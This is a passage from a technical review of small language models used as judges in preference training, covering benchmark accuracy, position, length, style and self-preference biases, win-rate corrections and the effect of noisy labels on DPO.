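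For a single prompt, AUC is the same as accuracy over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The two can differ when a benchmark pools scores from many prompts. A judge that gives high scores to all answers to easy questions and low scores to all answers to hard ones will have a pooled AUC above 0.5, even if it can't rank two answers to the same question. Telling easy questions from hard ones doesn't help in preference training, which only compares outputs for the same prompt. Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before they calculate AUC, which removes much of this effect.

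### Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the four benchmarks

Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a judge they trained from it using GRPO on 22,000 artificial pairs. For 17,000 user prompts, a model altered the instruction, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected output for the original prompt. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected output was a solution with a wrong final answer. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and earned a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each pair appeared in both orders within the same batch.

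The table gives accuracy in percent. JudgeBench scores use the 350 GPT-4o pairs and are position-consistent, while all other scores are single-order. The overall PPE score is the average of PPE's two halves.

| Judge | PPE overall | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zero-shot | 55.5 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
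| J1-Llama-8B, trained | 59.8 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, zero-shot | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |

The zero-shot 8B judge does better than guessing on every benchmark, but only slightly better on most. Its best result, on RewardBench, is an average over categories in which its accuracy varies widely: 92.7% on Chat, 74.7% on Reasoning, 64.4% on Safety and 46.1% on Chat Hard.

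Training raised the RewardBench score by 16 points, to the level of the 70B model, but raised the PPE score by only 4 points, closing less than half of the gap to that model. Two things probably inflate the RewardBench gain. Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of their judge to report. Their artificial pairs also resemble those in Chat Hard, where many rejected outputs answer a similar but different prompt. The Chat Hard score rose from 46.1% to 80.3%, while the Chat score barely changed. For a developer who wants to label ordinary outputs of a policy, PPE is the better guide to what this training achieved.

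Within PPE Correctness, the zero-shot 8B judge scored 62.9% on competition maths, 56.3% on general knowledge, 52.8% on following explicit instructions, 51.4% on graduate-level science and 50.1% on code. Some of these scores reflect the model's own ability, since it solves about half of the maths problems but is close to guessing on the science questions. The instruction-following score is more surprising, because the model follows about 80% of such instructions when it writes the answer. Complying with a length limit, for example, may be easier than checking which of two finished texts complied. Even the 70B model scored only 62.3% on instruction following.

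A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. The 40.9% on JudgeBench comes from a prompt that has the model write its own answer first, whereas the 32.3% in the table, on the same 350 pairs, comes from Whitehouse and colleagues' prompt. JudgeBench also counts a right verdict in one order and a tie in the other as correct, which helps a judge whose prompt allows ties. Frick and colleagues found that switching between two common prompts changed Claude 3.5's accuracy from 59% to 68%. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who writes a new prompt should test the judge again.

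### Other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its own 14-billion-parameter judge against many others on the same four benchmarks. These are the results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with Llama 3.3 70B for comparison.

| Model | Kind | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | general model | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
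| DeepSeek-R1-8B | general reasoning model | 56.6 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 37.9 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | trained judge | 55.8 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 37.8 |
| CompassJudger2-7B | trained judge | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| ArmoRM-8B | reward model | 55.8 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general model | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |

The JudgeBench and PPE columns look like those in the J1 table but measure something else. The JudgeBench scores cover all 620 pairs and seem to come from showing each pair in only one order. Llama 3.3 70B scored 63.1%, but Qian and colleagues also report that it got only 46.9% of pairs right in both orders. The PPE scores are below 50%, apparently because they include pairs that people voted a tie. Whitehouse and colleagues used 10,200 of the 16,038 pairs, so if the rest are ties, a judge that always picks a winner can't score above about 64%. Qwen2.5's 38.1% would then correspond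 to 60% on the pairs with a winner.

Llama 3.1 8B isn't in this comparison, but where the benchmarks match, it scores 9 points below Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench and 12 below it on RM-Bench. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same RewardBench score for Qwen2.5-7B (78.2%), along with 69.4% for the 3B version and 82.4% for the 14B. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B therefore judges about as well as the 3B Qwen model. It is popular as a judge more because it is available and already used in much research than because it is accurate.

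### Easy pairs, hard pairs and different answer keys

ArmoRM has the largest gap in the table, scoring 88% on RewardBench and 56% on JudgeBench. Much of the gap comes from how much the two outputs in a pair differ. When a RewardBench pair compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, the better answer is usually also longer, more fluent and better organised, so a judge has several ways to identify it. The two answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model and are similar in style, so the only reliable way to pick the better one is to work out which is correct.

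*JudgeBench* directly tests this explanation. Four large models answered the questions themselves, and their accuracy was close to their accuracy as judges. GPT-4o scored 54.6% at answering and 56.6% at judging, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. But GPT-4o was better at judging maths than at solving it (75% against 59%) and worse at judging code than at writing it (60% against 74%).

A model may be especially inaccurate when judging its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. Selection explains at least part of Claude's drop, because its own pairs come only from questions it sometimes gets wrong. A developer who uses one 8B model as both judge and policy faces the same problem, because the labels matter most on questions the model can't answer reliably.

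JudgeBench is no longer hard for good open models. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), open judges with 26 to 31 billion parameters score between 75% and 91% on it, so the 8B model's low score reflects its own limits rather than faulty pairs.

The source of the labels affects measured accuracy as much as the difficulty of the questions does. Checked answers are a firm standard, but they exist only for questions whose answers can be verified. Human votes cover the rest, but people disagree, and Lambert and colleagues note that this caps accuracy on older preference datasets at 60–70%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 76.5% on the checked half of PPE but only 68.0% on the votes. The 8B judge is therefore closer to the best available result on votes, where it scored 56.4%, than on checked answers, where it scored 54.7%.

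Many studies instead treat a much stronger model's verdicts as the correct answers. Small judges look far better by that standard. In an experiment described in a later section, Qwen3-8B agreed with a stronger judge 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. But a mistake that both judges make counts as a success. If a small judge agrees with a strong one on 80% of pairs, and the strong one is right on 80%, the small judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if it repeats all of the strong one's mistakes and adds its own, to 100%, if it disagrees only where the strong one is wrong. When both models favour long or well-formatted answers, the small judge's true accuracy is likely to be towards the lower end of that range.

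A reward computed by formula can still be a poor standard for measuring a judge's accuracy. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) used language models to judge attempts to land a simulated spacecraft and compared their choices with the simulator's reward. When one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the judges agreed with the reward only 62–66% of the time. But in three quarters of the timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs and had missed the bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention engines, so many of these "errors" were reasonable.

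### Comparing two outputs or scoring each

Yu used the same simulator to test whether judges are more reliable when they compare descriptions than when they score them. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged 2,046 text descriptions of how an attempt continued from a given moment. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs of descriptions in both orders, and ranked whole groups. Yu counted a tie as half right.

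Comparing was more accurate than scoring. Flash-Lite was right 65% of the time when comparing and 57% when scoring, and Flash was right 66% of the time when comparing and 55% when scoring. Ranking was almost as accurate as comparing. Scoring did worse mainly because it produced so many ties. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, and half of its pairs were tied. For pairs with a clear difference, comparing was 10–15 points more accurate, but when the two outcomes were nearly equal, every method was close to chance.

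These judges are large and closed, and judging a spacecraft's flight path differs from judging an essay. Whitehouse and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B instead slightly favor scoring answers separately over comparing them. When the model scored the answers in PPE Correctness separately, it gave the correct one the higher score in 42.9% of pairs and tied the two in 25.1%. Counting ties as half, as in Yu's study, gives 55%, about the same as its 54% when comparing. On JudgeBench, the same calculation gives 60% for scoring and 55% for comparing, but with only 350 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

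A developer can drop the pairs that the judge can't settle. Scoring both outputs takes two calls, as does comparing them in both orders. Scoring produced a definite winner in 75% of the PPE pairs, and 57% of those choices were right. Comparing gave the same result in both orders for only about half of the pairs, and 59% of those results were right. For this judge, scoring therefore yields many more usable labels, and they are nearly as accurate. Yu's advice to compare rather than score may hold for stronger judges, but there is little support for it here.

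### Testing a judge on 200 pairs

Since accuracy depends so much on the pairs, a developer should measure it on outputs of the policy in question. Suppose a person labels 200 such pairs and the judge agrees on 130 of them, or 65%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 72%. That is enough to show that the judge beats guessing, but not to tell a fairly useful judge from a barely useful one. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 2,200 labels.

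The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Five pairs from each of 40 prompts contain less information than 200 pairs from different prompts, because a judge that misinterprets a prompt will probably get several of that prompt's pairs wrong. The formula also ignores the uncertainty from errors in the person's labels.

### Correcting a win rate

A judge's mistakes also distort the win rates that developers use to track progress. Let $p$ be the true share of prompts on which the new policy's output is better, and let the judge be right with probability $a$ whichever output is better. The judge picks the new output when it is better and the verdict is right, or when it is worse and the verdict is wrong, so the reported win rate is $w = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$. Solving for $p$ gives

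$$p = \frac{w - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

If the judge is right 70% of the time and reports a win rate of 54%, the implied true win rate is (0.54 − 0.30)/0.40 = 60%. The formula corrects for random errors, which move every win rate towards 50%.

The correction also increases the sampling error. With 400 prompts, dividing by 0.40 raises the standard error from 2.5 points to 6.2, so the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 48% to 72%. The corrected figure better estimates the size of the improvement, but it is not stronger evidence that there was an improvement.

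All of this assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever output is better. It might instead be right 75% of the time when the new output is better but only 65% when the old one is, perhaps because new outputs are longer. If the two cases are equally common in the test, its accuracy is still 70%, but the implied win rate becomes (0.54 − 0.35)/0.40 = 47.5%, so the new policy is slightly worse than the old one. To detect this bias, a developer has to measure the judge's accuracy separately for pairs that the new output should win and pairs that it should lose, which leaves only about 100 labels for each in a test of 200.

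The formula also implies that a judge with 55% accuracy and unbiased errors can't give a new policy a win rate above 55%, even if the policy's output is better in every pair. If Llama 3.1 8B gives a new checkpoint a 65% win rate, either these pairs are much easier for it than those in PPE or it is responding to something other than quality.

### Outputs of neighbouring checkpoints

Checkpoints saved shortly after one another produce very similar outputs, so pairs of these outputs are about as hard to judge as the hardest pairs in these benchmarks. They are even harder in one respect, because many training pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, whereas every pair in JudgeBench and PPE Correctness contains one right answer and one wrong answer.

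Suppose a policy's accuracy on a set of questions rises from 60% to 61% between two checkpoints. If each checkpoint answers every question once, independently of the other, only the new one is right on 0.61 × 0.40 = 24.4% of questions, and only the old one on 0.39 × 0.60 = 23.4%. On the remaining 52%, both are right or both are wrong. A perfect judge that chose at random on those would give the new checkpoint a win rate of 50.5%. A judge with the 8B model's accuracy on PPE Correctness, about 54.4%, would give it 50.04%, and distinguishing that from 50% with the usual 95% confidence would take about five million comparisons. If the developer waited until the policy's accuracy reached 70%, about 50,000 would be enough.

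Yu had a version of this problem when using Flash-Lite to train a landing policy that had to finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge picked the left-hand landing in 98% of test pairs, but every attempt in the first set of training runs ended in a crash. An untrained policy almost always crashes, so the judge was comparing crashes with each other. The test had not covered such pairs, and the descriptions given to the judge left out the craft's speed. With better descriptions, the policies learned to finish on the left, but only 27% of attempts ended in a landing, compared with 92% when training used error-free comparisons. The judge was still right only 53% of the time on crashes of nearly equal severity.

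## Which biases does a small judge bring to the comparison?

Quality hardly influenced the judge's verdicts on Yu's nearly equal crashes, so they depended mostly on something else. If that was chance, the errors are random and mostly cancel out over many pairs. If it was a feature such as order or length, the errors consistently favor that feature, and the policy can learn to produce it.

Researchers usually test for a bias by changing one feature of an output without changing its quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) builds a test set this way. For features other than length, it uses only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one, because otherwise length could explain the result.

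### Position

Position bias is the easiest to measure, since swapping the order of two outputs doesn't change their quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran 15 judges through more than 150,000 evaluations of answers by about 40 models. The questions came from MT-Bench, which covers chat, and DevBench, which covers software development.

The study used three measures. Repetition stability is how often, when given the same prompt several times, the judge gives its most common reply. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same output in both orders, whether or not that output is better. Preference fairness shows which slot the judge favours when its verdicts are inconsistent, from −1 (always the first) to 1 (always the second). Its formula simplifies to the share of pairs in which the judge leans towards the second slot minus the share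 in which it leans towards the first.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Stability, DevBench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

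On MT-Bench, the 8B model was inconsistent on 31% of pairs but favoured each slot almost equally often. On DevBench, it was inconsistent on 53% of pairs, favouring the second slot in 39% and the first in 14%. If each inconsistent pair counted as a win for the favoured slot, a new policy exactly as good as the old one would win about 62% of DevBench comparisons with its output always shown second, and about 38% with it always shown first.

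The 8B model's MT-Bench figures are unreliable because a quarter of its replies were unusable. Its stability of 0.75 is also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues repeated each prompt three times, and a judge choosing at random between two options would score 0.75 on average. A perfectly stable judge that failed to reply a quarter of the time would also score 0.75, if failures count against it. On DevBench, where the judge could also declare a tie and every reply was usable, random choices would score 0.63, so the model's 0.79 shows some stability. The judges ran at temperature 1, and a lower temperature would remove some of this randomness.

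Shi and colleagues also found that judges are more consistent when one answer is clearly better, and that the length of the answers has very little effect on consistency. However, they estimated the gap in quality from the judge's own verdicts and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. If a judge often contradicts itself when comparing two models, the estimated gap between them is automatically small, which produces part of the correlation between quality gap and consistency.

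Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided this problem by using human ratings of 200 school texts and 200 student essays. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral model chose the same text in both orders for 70% of the quarter of school-text pairs with the closest human ratings, and for 92% of the quarter with ratings furthest apart. The figures were 57% and 96% for Gemma 3 12B, and 9% and 46% for Gemma 3 4B. Whenever Gemma 3 4B was inconsistent, it chose whichever text came first.

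The direction of the bias can also change with the task. When Ministral 3B was inconsistent, it favoured the first text 89% of the time on the school texts but only 2% of the time on the essays. A developer therefore can't correct for a judge's bias on one kind of prompt by measuring it on another.

Outputs of neighbouring checkpoints are usually close in quality, so they are the pairs most exposed to position bias. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues tested judges on answers from models of very different strength and on answers from a single model, as in preference training. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the single-model answers. In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% when the order of the answers was swapped, and the smaller but newer Qwen3-4B did so on 44%. A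 judge that chose randomly between a win, a loss and a tie would be inconsistent on 67%. The Llama model did worse than that, which can happen when a judge strongly favours one position. People were inconsistent on about a third of the complex pairs.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks slot A would give the same verdict every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but the largest position bias of the 21. Its rate of choosing slot A was 19 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 6 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

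Even large judges can show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four large judges had to choose between different summaries, and they picked the same slot in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. Soumik (2026), in another study called *Judging the Judges*, found a bias of at most 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, in five judges, of which the smallest of known size was Llama 3.3 70B. But the two answers in each pair were identical and the judges could declare a tie, so a judge only had to notice that the texts matched.

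The wording of the prompt can also bias a judge. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with arbitrary labels reduced this preference by 4 to 7 points. With one style of label, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points, so developers have reason to test whether such an instruction helps.

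### Random order and the two-order filter

Suppose a judge picks slot A regardless of content in 20% of pairs. In the other 80%, order has no effect and the judge picks the new output 55% of the time. The new output's measured win rate then depends on how the developer assigns the outputs to slots.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Win rate of the new output |
|---|---|---|
| New output always in slot B | 0.80 × 0.55 | 44% |
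| New output always in slot A | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55 | 64% |
| Random slot | 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.55 | 54% |
| Both orders, keeping only agreeing verdicts | (0.80 × 0.55) / 0.80 | 55% |

Suppose a small judge picks whichever output is in its favoured slot for a fifth of the pairs, and the new policy wins 55% of the rest. With a fixed order, that policy can look clearly worse or much better than its predecessor, depending on its slot. Random order makes the slot-driven verdicts random, which pulls the win rate slightly towards 50%. Judging each pair in both orders identifies those verdicts, and dropping them recovers the 55%, but this doubles the number of judge calls and loses a fifth of the pairs.

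Whether the filter is worth using depends on whether the developer is short of judge calls or pairs. With 1,000 judge calls, random order gives 1,000 verdicts and a win rate of 54%, which is 2.5 standard errors above 50%. The filter gives only 400 usable verdicts and a win rate of 55%, which is 2.0 standard errors above 50%. Random order is better for tracking progress when calls are limited. If the developer has only 500 pairs but can easily make more calls, as with a small local judge, the filter is better because its win rate is 2.0 standard errors above 50%, compared with 1.8 for random order.

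The filter also improves the training labels. Under random order, a fifth of the labels in this example are decided by chance, and DPO trains on them as if they were real preferences. The filter removes those pairs, most of which are so close that a correct label would have taught the policy little. The 55% therefore describes only the pairs that the judge could settle. Soumik keeps the other pairs as ties, and counting each tie as half a win brings the figure back to 54%.

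In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, the order of the two outputs changed whether Llama 3.1 8B was right on 48% of the PPE pairs. A filter that judges each pair in both orders and keeps only consistent verdicts would discard those pairs, so it would need almost four calls for each label it keeps.

The filter also can't remove a bias toward a property of the text itself, such as length. Suppose another judge has no position bias but picks the longer output regardless of quality in 20% of pairs, and is evenly split on the rest. If the new output is longer in 70% of pairs, its win rate is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 54%, although the policy has not improved. This judge picks the same output in both orders, so the filter keeps all its verdicts.

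If a judge has both biases, the filter can make the length bias look worse. Suppose slot A decides 20% of verdicts, length decides another 20% and favors the new output in 70% of those, and the remaining 60% are split evenly between the two outputs. With random order, the new output wins 54% of the time. The filter removes only the verdicts that the slot decided, so length decides 25% of the rest, and the win rate rises to 55%.

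### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer outputs that are no better than shorter ones. Counting how often the longer output wins isn't enough to establish this bias, because the longer output may contain something useful that the shorter one lacks.

Soumik had judges compare answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but deserved a tie. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so a preference for length is sometimes correct.

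Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often more complete and even an unbiased judge would probably show some correlation. A value so close to zero may result more from how they coded the verdicts than from how the judges behaved. Soumik's controlled pairs are better evidence, at least for the 70B model.

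*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measured how verbosity changed the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave to single answers. The positive version of the verbosity cue raised the average score slightly, from 5.84 to 6.00, while the negative version lowered it to 5.24. A small change in score can decide a comparison between two nearly equal outputs, but these results don't show how often it would.

Other models of this size can have the opposite bias and favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested 8B reward models on school maths problems, using solutions rewritten to be two or three times as long. A Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute for AI picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was the concise one and 56% when it was the verbose one. Skywork's Llama-based model had a smaller gap, at 75% and 68%. These models were trained to score answers, so their results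 don't carry over to a prompted judge, but developers still can't assume that an 8B labeller favours length.

When training has changed the typical length of the outputs, a simple check for length bias is to calculate the win rate separately for pairs in which the new output is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. For the biased judge in the example above, the two win rates are 60% and 40%, and their unweighted average is 50%, which correctly shows no improvement. If the judge's labels also train the policy, the bias can reinforce itself, as the next section explains.

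### Style and confident tone

Style bias is a preference for how an answer looks or sounds, regardless of what it says. Soumik compared Markdown and plain-text versions of the same content and found that style bias was the largest bias in most of the judges he tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 76 percentage points more often than plain text, and Llama 3.3 70B chose it 40 points more often. Four of the five judges also preferred Markdown more than people did. On a sample of 30 pairs, those judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Some preference might be justified, because Markdown can make an answer easier to read.

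Tone can also make a wrong answer look right. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs the plain statement that nothing in particular happens to hair and nails after death with the claim that it is "an indisputable fact" that they keep growing. In another pair, the wrong answer cites a 2021 paper for the claim that charging a phone past 100% kills it. A judge that knows the facts can ignore the tone, but an 8B judge often doesn't know them, so confidence and citations may be the only differences it can detect.

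In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the positive version of the authority cue left Llama 3.1 8B's average score almost unchanged at 5.86, but the negative version lowered it to 5.05, with the largest drops on questions about medicine and general knowledge. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases automatically, found that a 7B Mistral judge favoured more engaging, dramatic or descriptive answers, even when the additions were unnecessary.

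Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how heavily a larger judge penalises different faults. They rewrote the answers of a preference-tuned Llama 3 8B model and had GPT-4o-mini compare the rewritten answers with a fixed model's. Making the tone sarcastic cut the model's score by 96%, making the answers as short as possible cut it by 63%, and changing an important fact in every answer cut it by only 13%.

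One explanation is that the judge gives more weight to tone than to truth. Another is that it often missed the changed fact, while the sarcasm was obvious. Both have the same consequence for preference training, because errors the judge doesn't detect can't affect its labels. A smaller judge would presumably miss more of them.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately. Across the models they tested, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, since a judge that already prefers one answer may rate its style highly for that reason.

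To see what preference training had achieved, they then compared three Llama 3 8B models, each instruction-tuned on a different dataset, with versions further trained by DPO, all three using the same preference pairs. The table gives the change in points after DPO. The first three columns combine tests with known answers, and the last uses a GPT-4 judge's scores on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark.

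| Instruction-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases, and for Magpie it more than doubled, from 18.0 to 40.8. But world knowledge fell in all three, the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became much safer.

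The higher scores may well reflect answers that people would also prefer, since Arena-Hard's results correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena across eight leading models. But factual knowledge did not improve. The experiment covers one set of preference pairs and mainly one training method, so other data might have produced a better trade-off.

### A model's own text and its family's

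Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own output over another model's when its own is no better. Because a judge's output may win often by being better, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the win rate that a judge gives itself with the win rate that three stronger models give it. The difference was 25.6 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction tuning, and 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

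A judge's overall win rate for its own outputs can hide errors that cancel out. If the judge wrongly picks its own output in ten pairs and wrongly rejects it in ten others, the rate is still correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues looked only at pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). In such pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave an average probability of 39.1% that its own answer was better.

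That could be self-preference, but a model that couldn't answer a question well may also be unable to tell which answer to it is better. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. The judge favoured these answers almost as often, and only 6.8 of the 39.1 points were specific to its own answers. This excess was about zero or negative on general-knowledge and competition maths questions, and 9.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

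Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a smaller excess on AlpacaEval (4.9 points) but a larger one on general knowledge (10.3 points). Judges of this size therefore have a real but modest self-preference, and much of what earlier studies attributed to self-preference was ordinary inaccuracy.

A judge might also favour text by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats this family preference as a separate effect and tests whether it arises because such text is more predictable to the judge. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B showed little self-preference when grading short answers, and even less preference for sibling models. The effect might be stronger for essays, because short factual answers leave little room for a recognisable style.

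In an old-versus-new comparison, both outputs come from the same policy, so a judge's preference for that policy's model family mostly cancels out. But if the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, the old outputs resemble its own text more than the new ones do. Self-preference would then favour the old output and make progress look smaller. A later section covers policies trained with their own copy as judge.

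### Verdicts that run in circles

Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are non-transitive. A judge that chose at random would produce a circle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured non-transitivity by having judges compare answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and for 8% when they were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% in both cases, close to what coin tosses would give. Position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons for more than 96% of instructions. Averaging over both answer orders reduced non-transitivity for GPT-4-Turbo but not for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which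 often had no clear preference once position bias was removed.

Brocai and Becker tested open judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters, counting a verdict as a tie if it changed when the outputs were swapped. They found no true circles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They did find triples in which the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. These made up 27–29% of triples for Gemma 3 4B and 4–8% for the other open judges. Such verdicts can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

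Most apparent circles in small judges' preferences seem to come from close pairs and position bias, and the two-order filter removes many of them. Some circles remain even among GPT-4-Turbo's consistent verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs. For example, it might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness.

Win rates over many prompts are much less circular than single verdicts. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both answer orders and all instructions, no three of their 20 models beat one another in a circle, though the win rates weren't perfectly consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, so the two models would be expected to have the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of those comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%.

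A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can still be misled. If four successive checkpoints each win 55% of comparisons with their predecessor, then under the Bradley–Terry model the last should win about 69% against the starting model. The developer can check this by comparing those two directly, which takes one more batch of judge calls. A result near 50% would mean that the small gains did not add up, perhaps because the judge rewarded a different feature at each step. A result near 69% would mean that they did, but a steady bias towards longer outputs could also produce this result.

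## How do judging errors change what the policy learns?

If the outputs are shown in random order, roughly half of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's errors on the PPE pairs with checkable answers are random too, because they come from pairs where the verdict depends on the order. The model makes the other half whichever output comes first. Some of these may also be unrelated to any feature of the text, but others follow length or style. Random errors affect training differently from errors that follow length or style, and the two kinds need different remedies.

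### Random errors shrink a preference

Let $p$ be the probability that an error-free labeller prefers output A to output B. If the judge flips a share $e$ of labels regardless of content, the earlier formula for win rates also gives the probability that A gets the chosen label:

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so flips shrink every preference's distance from one half by the same factor. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies this formula to chatbot users who sometimes click at random, and uses $1-2e$ to measure how attentive a user is.

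With $e = 0.25$, a preference of 0.90 appears in the labels as 0.70, and its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.85. At its optimum, DPO matches the log-odds in the labels, so with $\beta = 0.1$ these noisy labels would multiply the odds of A over B by about 4,800, instead of the 3.5 billion calculated earlier for a 90% preference. The labels still push the policy towards A as long as $e$ is below one half. At one half they contain no information about the preference, and above it they push the policy towards B.

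Strong preferences shrink the most. At the same flip rate, log-odds of 0.20 (a 55% preference) fall by half, but log-odds of 4.60 (a 99% preference) fall to 1.07. However strong the true preference, the fitted log-odds can't exceed $\log 3$, or 1.10. The policy therefore learns preferences of different strengths almost equally only when they are all already strong.

Random errors also increase the amount of data needed for training. At $e = 0.25$, they halve the gap between $\tilde p$ and one half, so it takes about four times as many comparisons to tell with the same certainty whether $\tilde p$ is above or below one half. The general factor is $1/(1-2e)^2$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for the number of pairs needed to train a simplified policy to a given quality. The factor is about 6 for a judge that is right 70% of the time, and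 would be about 130 for one that is right 54.4% of the time, like the 8B model on PPE, if all the errors were random.

### A bias becomes part of the reward

Now suppose the judge also favours length. A fair judge's log-odds for $y_1$ over $y_2$ would be $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$, where $r$ is the quality reward. The biased judge adds $b$ for every extra token. If $\ell(y)$ is the length of $y$, its log-odds are

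$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) + b\,[\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)] = [r(y_1) + b\,\ell(y_1)] - [r(y_2) + b\,\ell(y_2)]$$

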